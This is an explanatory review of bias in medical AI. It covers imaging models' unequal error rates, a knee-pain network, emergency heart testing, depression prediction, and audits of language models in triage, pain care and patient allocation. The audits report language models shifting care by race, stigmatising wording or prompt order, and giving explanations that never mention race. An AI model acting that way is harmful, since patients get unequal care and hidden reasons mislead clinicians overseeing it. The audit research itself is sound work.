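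If radiologists underdiagnose Black patients, a fair model tested on labels based on their readings would seem to call too many Black patients ill. The 2021 study found that models called too few of them ill, so radiologists' underdiagnosis can't by itself explain the result. It could even make the measured gap smaller than the real one. Settling this would take labels that don't depend on a radiologist's opinion, such as the pain that patients report in studies of knee X-rays.

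### What separate thresholds would solve

Lowering group B's threshold to 0.5 gives both groups the same error rates, as the last column of the threshold table shows. If 100 of every 1,000 patients in group B are ill, the hospital will detect 15 more of them but also raise about 83 more false alarms. The change is probably worthwhile if a positive result only moves an X-ray up a radiologist's queue, but probably not if it leads to an invasive test.

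Lotfinia and colleagues recommend that developers and hospitals examine the threshold for each group before they retrain a model. Their own results support this advice, because networks they trained on equal numbers of X-rays from each racial group still had a typical difference of 10 points in false-positive rates, compared with 9 points for networks trained on the natural mix. They did not test whether separate thresholds would work in practice or harm another group.

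It would also require the hospital to use each patient's recorded race, which may be missing or wrong. Medicine has been removing similar race adjustments from kidney and lung formulas, although an adjustment that helps a neglected group get a diagnosis is easier to defend than one that delayed transplants.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also raise practical objections. It is difficult to estimate a reliable threshold for a small group, and the number of groups grows quickly: two sexes, four age bands and four racial groups require 32 thresholds. If the model is more accurate for one group than another, equalising both false-positive and false-negative rates can require deliberately making it worse for one of them.

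It may be possible to narrow racial gaps without using the patient's race. Lotfinia and colleagues cite work by Lotter, who narrowed a racial gap in underdiagnosis by setting different thresholds depending on whether the X-ray beam entered the chest from the front or the back. Yang and colleagues instead added the patient's group to CheXzero's test sentences, as in "The female patient has pneumonia", which reduced the gaps for cloudy lungs and "no finding" but not for pneumonia.

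Separate thresholds are a good answer to the claim that models can't read Black patients' X-rays properly, but they don't help the patients a model misses when a hospital uses one threshold for everyone. Doctors may have the same problem. Lotfinia and colleagues reanalysed a study of dermatologists and found no significant differences in AUC between groups of patients, but significant differences in all four comparisons of sensitivity or false positives.

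### Race in the image

Models can infer a patient's race from a chest X-ray, which radiologists mostly can't do. Yang and colleagues chose 480 Boston X-rays, balanced by race, sex and age, and trained a simple classifier on the numbers that CheXzero, a chest X-ray model, uses to represent an image. The classifier identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.78 and women with an AUC of 0.92. Three radiologists, each with over ten years' experience in chest imaging, were fairly good at recognising sex but barely better than chance at recognising race. Unlike the classifier, they had no training in the task.

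Networks trained specifically to recognise race do so even more accurately. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* reports AUCs of 0.92 to 0.99 among patients of similar body-mass index, whereas predicting race from body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55. In mammograms, breast density and age explained little of the networks' success. It is still unclear which features of an image reveal race.

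Many researchers suspect that this ability causes the unequal errors. For instance, a model might learn that Black patients' reports mention a certain disease less often and lower their scores for it. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* found that models for X-rays, eye images and skin images all carried information about race, sex or age and performed unequally across groups. It presents the information as a cause of the unequal performance.

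Glocker and colleagues object that a network can contain information without using it. They compare the problem to sorting shapes that also have colours. The measurements that separate circles from crosses may also separate blue from orange if weighted differently, even though colour plays no part in the decision about shape. Being able to extract race from a disease model is necessary but not sufficient to show that the model uses race.

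Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, took the internal numbers from six networks, subtracted the part that a linear formula could predict from the patient's race, and retrained the disease classifiers on the remainder. Accuracy hardly changed, with AUC falling by 0.0015 on average. Nor did the difference in AUC between the best- and worst-served racial groups, which went from 0.071 to 0.070. A separate check on CheXzero found an equally small drop in accuracy. Removing the signal for heart failure reduced accuracy about 12 times as much as removing the signal for race, although the networks revealed heart failure less clearly than race.

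This is good evidence against the simplest version of the theory, in which a model adds or subtracts a fixed amount for race, but more complicated versions remain possible. After the subtraction, a more flexible classifier could still identify race with an AUC of 0.91, and an equally flexible disease model might use the remaining information about race. The researchers also kept the networks' internal settings fixed, while developers usually adjust these for the task before hospitals use the networks. Finally, they measured the gap as the difference in AUC between groups, but Lotfinia and colleagues found the clearest racial differences in false positives at the threshold.

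Lotfinia and colleagues also trained the usual simple classifiers on the output of a network with random settings, which had learned nothing about disease or race. The typical racial difference in false positives was 9 points, the same as for the trained networks. The gap can therefore appear even when the network hasn't learned to recognise race, though the simple classifiers could still pick up traces of race in the random output.

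Nobody has yet shown that the ability to infer race causes these models' errors. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* proposes testing this more directly by varying how strongly a model encodes a patient's characteristics and checking whether its unfairness rises and falls accordingly.

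## Models trained on what happened to patients

Labels taken from radiologists' reports omit whatever the radiologists overlooked. *Machine learning for healthcare that matters* argues that training on clinicians' decisions also limits models to clinicians' current performance. It recommends labels such as death or the pain a patient reports. Models trained on such labels provide the most direct evidence that software can expose bias in clinical judgement.

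### Pain that the standard grade misses

The main example in Grote and Keeling's paper is Pierson and colleagues' 2021 network for reading knee X-rays. Radiologists' standard 0-to-4 arthritis grade leaves most of Black Americans' extra knee pain unexplained. Either the extra pain comes from outside the knee, for example from stress, or the grade misses physical damage. The answer affects treatment, because surgery and physiotherapy act on the knee itself.

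The data came from a long-running study of Americans aged 45 to 79 who had knee arthritis or a high risk of it. At up to five visits over four years, participants had both knees X-rayed and answered questions about pain during activities such as straightening the leg. Their answers gave each knee a score from 0 (the worst pain) to 100 (none). The researchers trained the network on data from 2,877 people to predict this score from the X-ray alone, then tested it on another 1,295.

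In the test group, Black patients' scores were 10.6 points worse on average than everyone else's. To find out how much of this gap a measure of severity could account for, the researchers fitted the equation

pain score = a + b × severity + g × (1 if Black, 0 if not).

Here g is the gap between Black patients and others whose knees look equally bad. The researchers fitted the equation twice, measuring severity first by the radiologists' grade and then by the network's prediction, and repeated both fits for income and education.

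| Groups compared | Gap in pain score | Gap left after the radiologists' grade | Gap left after the network's score | Share accounted for by each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients and others | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 | 9% and 43% |
| Lower and higher income | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 16% and 32% |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 | 8% and 30% |

For race, the margins of error were 3% to 16% for the grade and 33% to 56% for the network. The network did almost as well when the researchers sorted its scores into five levels of the same sizes as the five grades, so its advantage did not come from using a finer scale. The two five-level scales agreed on only 49% of knees. Among patients who also had MRI scans, which show far more than an X-ray, radiologists' readings of the scans accounted for 2% of the racial gap, and the network's reading of the X-ray accounted for 52%.

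The network was still poor at predicting how much a particular knee hurt, explaining 16% of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10% for the grade. A surgeon can ask the patient about pain, so the score is useful mainly as evidence that the pain has a visible physical cause.

That evidence could affect who gets a new knee. American guidelines require only some visible damage, but in practice patients with higher grades are more likely to have the operation. In the study's simulation, 11% of Black patients' knees qualified under a rule that offered surgery for severe pain combined with a grade of 3 or 4. Replacing the grade with the network's score, while keeping the number of knees rated as severe the same, raised this to 22%. The share of Black patients' knees that were severely painful but did not qualify fell from 51% to 40%.

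In the same data, Black patients had 22% lower odds of knee surgery than other patients and about twice the odds of taking opioids. The simulation suggests one reason, but the researchers could not observe how surgeons decided. It is also unknown whether a knee replacement would relieve the pain of someone with a high network score and a low grade.

### Whether the pain is in the knee

Jure Leskovec, one of the researchers, said in Stanford HAI's *A Better Measuring Stick* (2021) that "the pain is in the knee". Grote and Keeling object that the study offers no causal explanation, and that stress or physically harder jobs could also produce the racial gap. The results support a position between the two, because more than half of the gap remained after adjustment for the network's score. *Machine learning for healthcare that matters* is therefore wrong to say that the model eliminated the disparity.

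Even the 43% could be too high if the network can recognise race, as other networks can from chest X-rays. Suppose Black and White patients had identical knees, but Black patients reported ten points more pain because of stress. A network that recognised Black patients and added ten points to their predicted pain would seem to explain the whole gap without finding anything wrong with their knees.

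The score predicted pain within each racial group, so it contains more than race, but race could still account for part of the 43%. As a better test, the researchers trained a network without any Black patients, so it could not have learned that Black patients report more pain. This network accounted for roughly 20% of the racial gap, 2.3 times as much as the radiologists' grade did. Networks trained on mixed samples of the same size averaged 4.9 times as much as the grade. They may have learned to see damage that is more common in Black patients' knees, or to recognise race, so 20% is the more cautious estimate.

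The result held up when the researchers trained the network at four of the study's five sites and tested it at the fifth. The network then accounted for 31% of the racial gap on average, compared with 7% for the grade. There appears to be no published replication of the racial result in different patients.

*Racial disparities in pain and total knee arthroplasty across knee osteoarthritis phenotypes* (Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mismatch between pain and X-rays at a large health system in Atlanta. The researchers sorted 20,030 patients into three clusters by age, X-ray grade, pain and other illnesses. Black patients made up 54% of the cluster whose pain was out of proportion to their X-rays, and 29% of the cluster with the most visible damage. Patients in the first of these clusters were slower to get a knee replacement, even after the researchers adjusted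 for pain, X-ray grade, age, sex and race. They did not test whether a network could detect the cause of the extra pain.

No hospital appears to choose patients for surgery using a score trained on patients' pain. *Use of Artificial Intelligence on Imaging and Preoperatory Planning of the Knee*, a review of the wider field, found that most studies were single-centre and that few examined bias in their training data.

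### When only tested patients have results

Everyone in the knee study had an X-ray and answered the questionnaire, whatever their doctors thought. In ordinary care, patients doctors choose not to test have no result, which makes it hard to compare doctors with a model.

Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 40% risk of a blocked heart artery. Doctors test 40 of them and find 16 blockages, as the model predicted. These results don't show how many blockages the doctors missed among the other 60 patients, because that depends on how they chose whom to test. If they chose at random, they missed about 24, but if they left out patients whose electrocardiograms looked normal, they missed perhaps only three.

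Mullainathan and Obermeyer faced this problem in their heart-attack study. Doctors ordered a stress test or catheterisation after 2.9% of emergency visits, and 14.6% of those tests led to a stent or bypass surgery. The researchers divided the tested patients into five equal groups by predicted risk and applied the same cut-offs to the untested patients.

| Predicted risk | Share of tests that led to treatment | Cost per year of life gained | Share of all patients in this risk range whom doctors tested |
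|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1.1% | $1,352,466 | 1.2% |
| Second | 3.6% | $318,603 | 1.7% |
| Third | 7.0% | $192,482 | 4.7% |
| Fourth | 16.8% | $114,146 | 8.8% |
| Highest | 42.9% | $46,017 | 38.3% |

Missing results don't affect the finding of over-testing, since all of these patients had a test. At a common limit of $150,000 per year of life, 62% of the tests were not worth the cost. The last column also suggests under-testing, because doctors did not test most of the patients at highest risk, though they may have had good reasons that the records don't show.

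The untested patients had no test results, so the researchers looked at what happened to them over the next 30 days. Among the 0.9% with the highest predicted risk, 8.3% died, had a dangerous heart rhythm or turned out to have heart damage. This is about four times the 2% risk at which doctors should consider testing.

If doctors had recognised the danger but thought these patients too frail for treatment, they would still have ordered an electrocardiogram or a troponin test, which are cheap and help to guide other care. The researchers therefore looked separately at patients who had not had one of these tests. Among the untested patients in the top quarter of predicted risk, 7.5% had a serious event, compared with 4.3% of those without an electrocardiogram and 6.6% of those without a troponin test. Doctors evidently had information that the model lacked, but they also missed many patients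 who were in danger.

### What busy and cautious shifts reveal

The strongest evidence would come from testing some high-risk patients at random. The researchers used differences between shifts of triage staff as a substitute. A nurse who notices that a patient is sweating and mentions it to the doctor makes a test more likely, and patients don't choose which nurses are on duty. The analysis covered the first visits of 123,289 patients. In simplified form, the equation was

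death within a year = β₀ + β₁S + β₂R + β₃(S × R) + adjustments for date and time.

S is the share of the shift's other patients who had a test, and R is the patient's predicted risk. If β₃ is negative, arriving on a shift that tests more lowers the chance of death more for high-risk patients than for low-risk ones.

Across all patients, the shift made no clear difference to deaths. But among the highest-risk fifth, one-year mortality was 2.6 percentage points lower on the shifts with the most testing than on those with the least, a reduction of about a third. This estimate is based on a β₃ of −0.43 (standard error 0.20).

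The direction of this result is more believable than its size. Doctors tested 32.3% of the highest-risk patients on shifts in the top quarter for testing, and 5.8% on shifts in the bottom quarter. Even if testing differed by that much, a 2.6-point fall in mortality would mean that every ten extra tests prevented about one death. That effect seems too large when only 7.7% of these patients died within a year. The standard error is also wide enough that the true effect could be much smaller. Patients on shifts with more testing may have received better care in other ways, although the researchers argue that lower-risk patients would then have benefited too.

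Doctors therefore tested too many low-risk patients and too few high-risk ones. In a conservative simulation of better testing, the number of tests fell by 47%, and 29% of the remaining tests went to patients whom doctors had not tested. Telling doctors to test less would not achieve this, because the shifts that tested less cut back on high-risk patients as well as low-risk ones.

The researchers found the same pattern in 4.4 million visits by Medicare patients, who are mostly over 65. In these visits, 53% of tests appeared wasteful, and the number of missed patients was at least 18% of the number tested. The records had no electrocardiograms or laboratory results, so the researchers could not check as carefully whether doctors had good reasons for leaving patients untested.

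### Rules of thumb, race and sex

The study also supports the claim that doctors rely on simple rules of thumb. Mullainathan and Obermeyer built a series of formulas to predict risk, each using more variables than the last. The one that best matched doctors' decisions used 49 variables, while the one that best predicted blockages used 224. Doctors gave roughly the right weight to most of the 49 but too much to chest pain, the textbook symptom. At the same predicted risk, patients with chest pain were 16 percentage points more likely to be tested. More experienced doctors matched their tests to risk somewhat better.

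These results concern error in general. Overlooking heart attacks without chest pain is a serious mistake, but it is a bias against a group only if that group's heart attacks more often lack chest pain. The researchers reported little about race and sex. After adjustment for predicted risk, doctors tested women slightly more than their risk warranted and Hispanic patients slightly less, even though women made up 61% of all visits and only 46% of those with a test. The paper's text mentions no such result for Black patients.

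The finding for women depends on the label, which was whether a tested patient received a stent or bypass surgery. If cardiologists treat women less readily than men with the same blockage, the model will underestimate women's risk, and doctors will seem to test women too often. Results based on later deaths and heart damage avoid this problem, but the researchers did not report them by sex.

### Depression after childbirth

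The choice of label also matters in predicting depression after birth. Doctors often miss it, and Black and Latina women are less likely than White women to start treatment. Earlier models used recorded diagnoses and prescriptions as the label, and they predicted a higher risk for White women than for Black women. In *Evaluating Bias-Mitigated Predictive Models of Perinatal Mood and Anxiety Disorders*, Wong, Saini and colleagues (2024) instead predicted whether a woman would score above the cut-off on a depression questionnaire. Their Los Angeles hospital gave the questionnaire to every patient after a live birth, so few results were missing.

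Among 19,430 patients, women from racial and ethnic minorities had 38% to 47% higher odds of a positive result than non-Hispanic White women, depending on the questionnaire. The models missed positive results less often in minority women, with a false-negative rate 18 percentage points lower than for White women.

This result is weaker than it seems, because the models also flagged minority women more often, by 24 points. Flagging at random could produce a similar gap in missed cases. If a hospital picked 40% of White women and 64% of minority women by lottery, it would miss 60% and 36% of those with depression. The models did only a little better than a lottery, with AUCs of 0.60 to 0.64. They also exaggerated the real difference in depression rates between the groups, since odds ratios of 1.38 and 1.47 imply a gap of at most about ten points. These models shifted more of the missed cases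 onto White women than the earlier models did.

Wong and colleagues then gave some records extra weight in training, including those of White women who had screened positive. The label stayed the same, but the false-negative rate for minority women went from 18 points below White women's to about two points above it. The researchers worried that this correction could bring back the old bias. One could also argue that it made the models more equal, since the two groups' false-negative rates were now almost the same.

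### How much the label decides

The depression study is therefore a poor test of how much the choice of label matters. The researchers didn't train a second model on diagnoses from the same women, so the comparison with earlier models also reflects differences in hospitals and methods. The audit of the cost-based algorithm is a better test because it changed only the label. That change almost doubled the share of places that went to Black patients.

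The knee study shows that a model may need a mixed training sample as well as a good label. Networks trained on mixed samples accounted for about twice as much of the racial gap as the network trained without Black patients, though both used reported pain as the label. *Assessing Pain Research* calls the knee result uncommon and warns that machine learning more often risks preserving or increasing disparities.

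Whether a model is judged biased can also depend on how bias is measured. In Chicago, Huang and colleagues used a questionnaire label like the one in Los Angeles but concluded that their model was biased against Black and Latina women, because its AUC was lower for them. Wong and colleagues suggest that the Chicago model may also have missed fewer of these women while raising more false alarms. If so, the two models could have behaved similarly.

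Labels based on patients' experience have biases of their own. According to studies that Wong and colleagues cite, low-income Black women report milder symptoms on depression questionnaires than other women with the same diagnosis. A hospital can partly correct for this by lowering the questionnaire's cut-off score, which is easier than recovering missed diagnoses. Even death, seemingly the most objective label, can reflect a doctor's decision to withdraw life support.

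## Language models given the same case with a different patient

A model trained on patients' outcomes makes one kind of prediction, which its developers chose in advance. A large language model (LLM), which is trained on text and generates text, will respond to almost any question about a written case, such as how urgently a patient needs care or how much morphine to give. These responses aren't based on a single label that researchers could check for bias, so researchers rely on counterfactual audits, in which they change only the patient's race, sex or other identity and compare the responses.

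Some audits find that models' answers differ greatly between patients, while others find no differences beyond what chance could explain. When recent audits find a racial difference, it mostly favours Black patients, the opposite of the usual pattern in hospital records.

### Answers that change when nothing else does

LLMs normally generate text partly at random, so a model can give different answers to the same question. An audit that runs each case once with a White patient and once with a Black patient will therefore find some changed decisions even if race has no effect on the model's answers.

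*Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured how often language models change their answers when the case stays the same. The researchers gave six models 16 invented cases, each up to ten times, and scored six yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to admit the patient. For a model identified as Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, two answers to the same question differed 8.7% of the time. The rate was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, although the researchers gave the model no criteria for advising caution. Across the six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

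They call this rate the instability floor, and an audit's flip rate (the share of cases in which a new identity changes the decision) is hard to interpret without it. In an earlier audit of emergency triage, Young and Matthews found that switching the patient's sex changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of decisions, depending on which of five commercial models they tested. They did not measure the models' instability floors, so their results don't show how many of the changes were due to the switch.

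A flip rate close to the floor doesn't prove that a model is fair, either. Let p_W and p_B be the probabilities that the model admits the White and the Black version of a patient. The floor for each version is 2p(1 − p), the chance that one of two answers is yes and the other no. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that

expected flip rate = (floor_W + floor_B)/2 + (p_W − p_B)².

Even a serious bias adds very little to the flip rate, because the difference between the two admission rates is squared. If a model admits the White version of a patient 50% of the time and the Black version 40% of the time, the floors (the flip rates expected from asking about the same version twice) are 50% and 48%. The expected flip rate between versions is the average of the floors, 49%, plus the squared difference, 1%, which comes to 50%. Researchers would expect the same rate if they asked about the White patient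 twice.

The direction of the changes would still reveal the bias. In 1,000 such pairs of answers, the model would admit only the White patient about 300 times and only the Black patient about 200 times. If race made no difference, the two numbers would be roughly equal.

Users can reduce the randomness with a setting called temperature. When Bellibatlu and colleagues set it to zero, three of the four models they ran on their own computer stopped giving contradictory answers. A model running on an outside company's servers still gave them about 2% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5, which they tested only at its usual settings, gave the same answer all ten times for 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision. The disagreement came from a minority of borderline decisions, which are also the ones a patient's identity could most easily change.

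### The first large audits

Zack and colleagues published the best-known early audit in 2024. *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they found racial and sexual bias in the answers OpenAI's GPT-4 gave when it diagnosed written cases and planned their care. GPT-4 also produced stereotypes when asked to invent patients. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) notes that when asked for a case of sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, it described a Black patient 97% of the time. Such stereotypes could distort teaching materials, but they don't show how the model would treat a real patient.

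Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York tested decisions on a far larger scale in 2025. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient profiles, and collected 1.7 million recommendations, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Mount Sinai flags AI bias in clinical decision-making*. Their advice on urgency, scans and mental-health referral varied with the patient's identity. For some groups, the models recommended mental-health assessments six to seven times as often as the cases warranted.

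With so many answers, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant, so the size of each gap matters more than its p-value. Omar and colleagues checked for instability by running 100 of the cases five times and found no significant difference between the runs. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that this check can miss changes in individual cases. If a model admits 40 of 100 patients in every run, its totals look stable even if the 40 patients differ each time.

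### Who is seen first

Several audits from 2026 concern triage levels, which run from 1 (needs immediate care) to 5 (can wait). Lee and colleagues made 12 versions of each of 190 real patients' cases, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial groups, and asked seven models for a triage level. Five models gave significantly different levels to different races. GPT-4o mini had the widest gap, rating Native Hawaiian women 2.38 on average and White men with identical symptoms 3.05.

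The paper's text describes White men as the lowest priority in every model, but its results show this for two of the seven, with a tie in a third. In the other four, the lowest priority was American Indian men or women, Black men, or Native Hawaiian men, so the models' preferences differed.

The gap between Native Hawaiian women and White men fell from 0.66 to 0.23 of a level when GPT-4o mini was asked to reason step by step. Some of that improvement could come from a different mix of patients. The model's averages are all multiples of 1/65 in the first test and of 1/129 in the second, which suggests that they cover 65 and 129 patients instead of all 190. o3-mini, a model built to reason before it answers, provides better evidence that reasoning helps, because it showed no significant differences. However, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was not built that way, also showed no significant differences.

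Wang, Wang and Yang found a more consistent pattern in *Disparity Laundering* (October 2026). They tested five open-weight models, which hospitals can download and run themselves, on 120 real emergency cases. Changing the patient's recorded race between Black and White changed the triage level in 6.2% to 10.6% of readings. The models rated the Black version of the patient more urgent in 462 of the 574 changes and the White version more urgent in 112. Many models change their answers that often for no reason, so the rate alone would prove little, but random changes should have split about evenly. The 574 changes are not independent, because the researchers ran each case 12 times per model, but the imbalance appeared in all five models.

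The researchers mainly wanted to know whether a team of models would correct such a bias. Five copies of one model answered separately, read some or all of each other's answers over two rounds, and then made a joint decision. The models rated Black patients as more urgent in all 20 combinations of model and team structure. Discussion can correct a mistake that only one copy makes, but all five copies had the same bias.

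Most of the attempted repairs also failed. The researchers told the final step to be fair, and separately removed every mention of race from its input. Neither helped much, because the triage numbers in the earlier answers already contained the difference. Telling every copy to correct its own bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations. Removing race from the case before any copy saw it necessarily eliminated the gap, and left accuracy about the same. In a separate run, the copies also explained their answers. None of the 1,983 explanations behind decisions that differed between the two versions of a patient mentioned race. Someone reading only the model's stated reasons would have missed this bias, as can also happen with doctors.

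On average, the teams rated Black patients only 0.02 to 0.07 of a level more urgent, equivalent to moving two to seven of every 100 up one level. The models were about equally accurate for both groups when compared with the triage levels nurses had given. Because the models tended to rate patients as less urgent than the nurses had, moving some Black patients up often brought their ratings slightly closer to the nurses'. A White patient rated less urgent than a Black patient with the same symptoms would still wait longer, and Wang and colleagues count this as a harm even though it runs against the historical pattern.

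### Choosing between two equal patients

The largest racial differences come from *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model* (Gandhi and Balas, 2026), an audit that made a version of GPT-5 choose which of two patients should get a single place, such as an early specialist appointment. Gandhi and Balas told the model that both patients had the same need, prognosis and expected benefit, and varied eight other facts about them. The model made 30,618 such choices in October 2025.

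| Patient's characteristic | Compared with | Change in the chance of being chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | White | +31 points |
| Black | White | +16 points |
| Asian | White | +13 points |
| Woman | Man | +7 points |
| Unemployed | Hourly worker | −3 points |
| Aged 90 | Aged 60 | −9 points |
| Major donor to the hospital | Not a donor | −18 points |
| Friend of the hospital's leaders | No connection | −19 points |
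| High-status job | Hourly worker | −20 points |

Gandhi and Balas contrast this with the special treatment that human staff often give donors and well-connected patients. The model did the reverse, but it didn't consistently favor disadvantaged patients, since it also ranked unemployed people slightly below hourly workers and 90-year-olds well below 60-year-olds.

The paper also reports that the odds of being chosen were eight times as high for Black patients as for White ones. From an even chance, that would mean a probability of 89%, yet the table implies 66%. The likely reason is that the model usually chose whichever patient came first in the prompt (76.6% of the time overall). If it chose the first of two otherwise identical White patients 94% of the time, making the first patient Black could raise this only to about 99%. Making the second patient Black would raise that patient's chance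 from 6% to about 34%. The average of 99% and 34% is about 66%. A hospital that used this model would have allocated places largely by the order in which patients were listed.

The results were reasonably stable: when a question was repeated, the model gave its most common answer 92.9% of the time. But the prompt did not allow it to call a tie or suggest a coin toss. Because the patients did not differ clinically, the model had to choose between them using irrelevant facts. Gandhi and Balas acknowledge that this probably exaggerates what would happen in practice, where two patients are seldom exactly equal.

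### Pain ratings and opioids

The strongest evidence against racial bias in LLMs comes from Young and Matthews, who published two studies of pain treatment in November 2026. Pain is a good test because Black patients and women have long received less treatment for it. The first study gave six cases of acute pain to four open-weight models. The second gave those cases to 17 models, and gave most of the models another 50 cases written by a clinician. It covered 24 configurations, counting different settings of the same model separately. The researchers compared each patient identity with a White man in the same case. Some tests stated the patient's race and sex and others gave only a name, although the 50 clinician-written cases still used "he" or "she".

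The second study made 1,386 comparisons, so some would look significant by luck unless held to a stricter standard than usual. None met that standard. At the usual 5% level, 25 were significant, while chance would produce about 69 if the comparisons were independent. They weren't, because they shared the same answers for the White male patient, so it is unclear what number to compare the 25 with.

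In the 50 cases, every group's average pain rating was almost certainly within about a quarter of a point of the White man's on a scale from 0 to 10. Too small a study therefore isn't a good explanation for the failure to find a difference in these ratings.

The evidence on opioids is weaker. With only six cases, the first study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often models recommended a strong opioid. That is larger than the 17-point gap between Black and White patients with broken limbs in hospital records. The 50 cases narrowed the uncertainty to about 16 points at worst, and most of the differences were within ten points. But many configurations had little room to discriminate, because an opioid was the right answer in all 50 cases and nine of the 17 configurations tested on them offered one to the White man at least 95% of the time.

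When the researchers applied a looser correction within each configuration, six differences remained statistically significant. All six favoured Black patients, who received higher pain ratings or were offered opioids more often. Models rated Black patients' pain higher than White patients' in 15 of 17 configurations when the prompt stated race, typically by 0.03 points, and in 12 of 17 when it gave only names.

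The choice of names nearly produced a false result. Google's Gemma 3 gave an average pain rating of 7.67 to a patient called Greg Baker, and between 7.73 and 7.83 to patients with the other 15 names, including Todd Walsh, the only other White man. If Greg Baker had been the only White man in the audit, Gemma would have seemed to rate everyone else's pain higher than a White man's.

The recommended treatment depended much more on the model than on the patient. For the same White man, Gemma recommended the high opioid dose in 6% of answers and Meta's Llama 3.2 in 93%. Running Gemma at higher numerical precision through an outside provider, with different software and prompts, raised its rate by about 25 percentage points. So a hospital could change its patients' treatment considerably by moving a model to another server, and an audit done before the move would no longer apply.

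### Doubt, blame and psychiatric history

Other audits keep the patient's race the same but change what the notes imply about the patient's character. For *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) wrote neutral notes about patients with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis or fibromyalgia, a condition that causes widespread pain. They then replaced up to 21 phrases with stigmatising ones, keeping the test results and vital signs the same. For example, a patient who "still has 10/10 pain" became one who "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10.'"

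All nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, recommended less intensive care when given the stigmatising notes. A single stigmatising sentence changed the recommendations significantly, and more sentences changed them further. Expressions of doubt about the patient's symptoms had the largest effect on treatment. The researchers also varied each patient's name, age, sex and race or sexual orientation, but these affected the recommendations far less than the wording did.

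This audit also lacked a baseline, because the researchers didn't test a neutral rewording of the notes. Some of the effect of a single sentence could therefore come from changing the text at all, though that can't explain why the effect grew with each added phrase and nearly always went in the same direction. A more serious limitation is that the scoring treated the most intensive option as the best. For the man with sickle cell disease, that option was four times the dose of hydromorphone in the next one down, which would not be right for every patient.

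Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center avoided that problem by using real patients' later outcomes. They paired emergency patients who looked equally ill on arrival, only one of whom later got worse, and asked several models which to see first. They then added a detail to the record of the patient who got worse. Alexander reports that across 221,556 comparisons and 18 kinds of detail, a psychiatric history moved the model's choice away from that patient in up to 9.5% of comparisons, and a label as a frequent visitor did so in up to 9.4%. Stigmatising phrases caused harmful changes more often than neutral phrases with the same meaning, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Homelessness and substance use also caused harmful changes, according to Young and Matthews, but race, language and insurance did not consistently do so.

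Some of these shifts might be reasonable on average. If frequent visitors are less likely than others to deteriorate, a model that gives them lower priority is using real information, but this test would still count the result as harm. That doesn't justify the extra effect of stigmatising wording, since the facts were the same.

A model that ignores race could still disadvantage Black patients through such wording, because staff use it more often in notes about them. As with doctors, the average effect would probably be small. Other indirect clues could add to it. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) tested 32 such clues, each in a positive and a negative version, and reported that they led to discriminatory triage.

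### Why the audits disagree

| Audit | Models | Task | Effect of race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zack and colleagues | GPT-4 | Diagnose and plan care | Biased and stereotyped answers |
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude 3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and others | Rate urgency | Significant in five of seven models, in varying directions |
| Gandhi and Balas | A version of GPT-5 | Choose between two equal patients | Black patients favoured by 16 points |
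| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3, Mistral, MedGemma, Phi-4, Llama | Rate urgency | Black patients favoured by 0.02 to 0.07 of a level |
| Jarrett and colleagues | Several | Choose between two real patients | No consistent harm |
| Young and Matthews | GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Beam and 13 others | Rate pain and choose treatment | None after correction |

Some of the disagreement comes from the age of the models. GPT-2 and GPT-3 treated patients significantly differently by race and sex on Q-Pain, the collection from which Young and Matthews took their 50 cases. Those models came before the training that teaches an LLM to follow instructions and avoid offensive answers. Young and Matthews suggest that this training removed the most direct form of the bias, while Lee and colleagues suggest that such training could have created new preferences for minority patients. Both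 ideas fit the results, but neither study tested them.

The GPT-5 version showed some of the largest effects, so newer models are not simply less biased. The task seems to matter more than the model's age. Suppose a model scores each patient's urgency out of 100 and gives Black patients one extra point. Comparing the scores would show a difference too small to affect anyone's care, but if the model had to choose between two equally ill patients, it could pick the Black patient every time. In Gandhi and Balas's audit, the scores also differed, by 13 points out of 100, but the model produced them while comparing two patients and may have adjusted them to fit its choice.

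The two most recent studies in the table disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Wang and colleagues emphasise that the bias always went in the same direction, and Young and Matthews that no difference remained significant after correction. But both found slight shifts towards Black patients in most of the models they tested, though they measured them on different scales. Whether such a shift matters depends on the decision. In triage, a small shift can decide which of two patients waits, but a few hundredths of a point on a pain scale will not change anyone's treatment.

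An audit's results also depend on how the model learns the patient's identity. Most audits state it outright, as in "a 38-year-old Black woman", which may make a model more careful than an ordinary record would. Young and Matthews cite a study of 14.8 million prompts, not confined to medicine, in which different clues to the same identity led to different conclusions about bias. They also cite an audit of hiring, lending and medical triage that changed only the names. None of its 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and asking the model to rank people instead of rating them changed the results about as much as the names did.

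Whether researchers find a bias can also depend on the outcome they choose. In a trial run, Young and Matthews included the patient's own pain rating in the case, and the models repeated that number in 61% to 100% of their answers. An audit based on those cases would have found no bias because the models were copying the rating instead of assessing the pain. Measures of accuracy can also miss a bias. The models in *Disparity Laundering* were about equally accurate for Black and White patients but still gave the two groups different priority.

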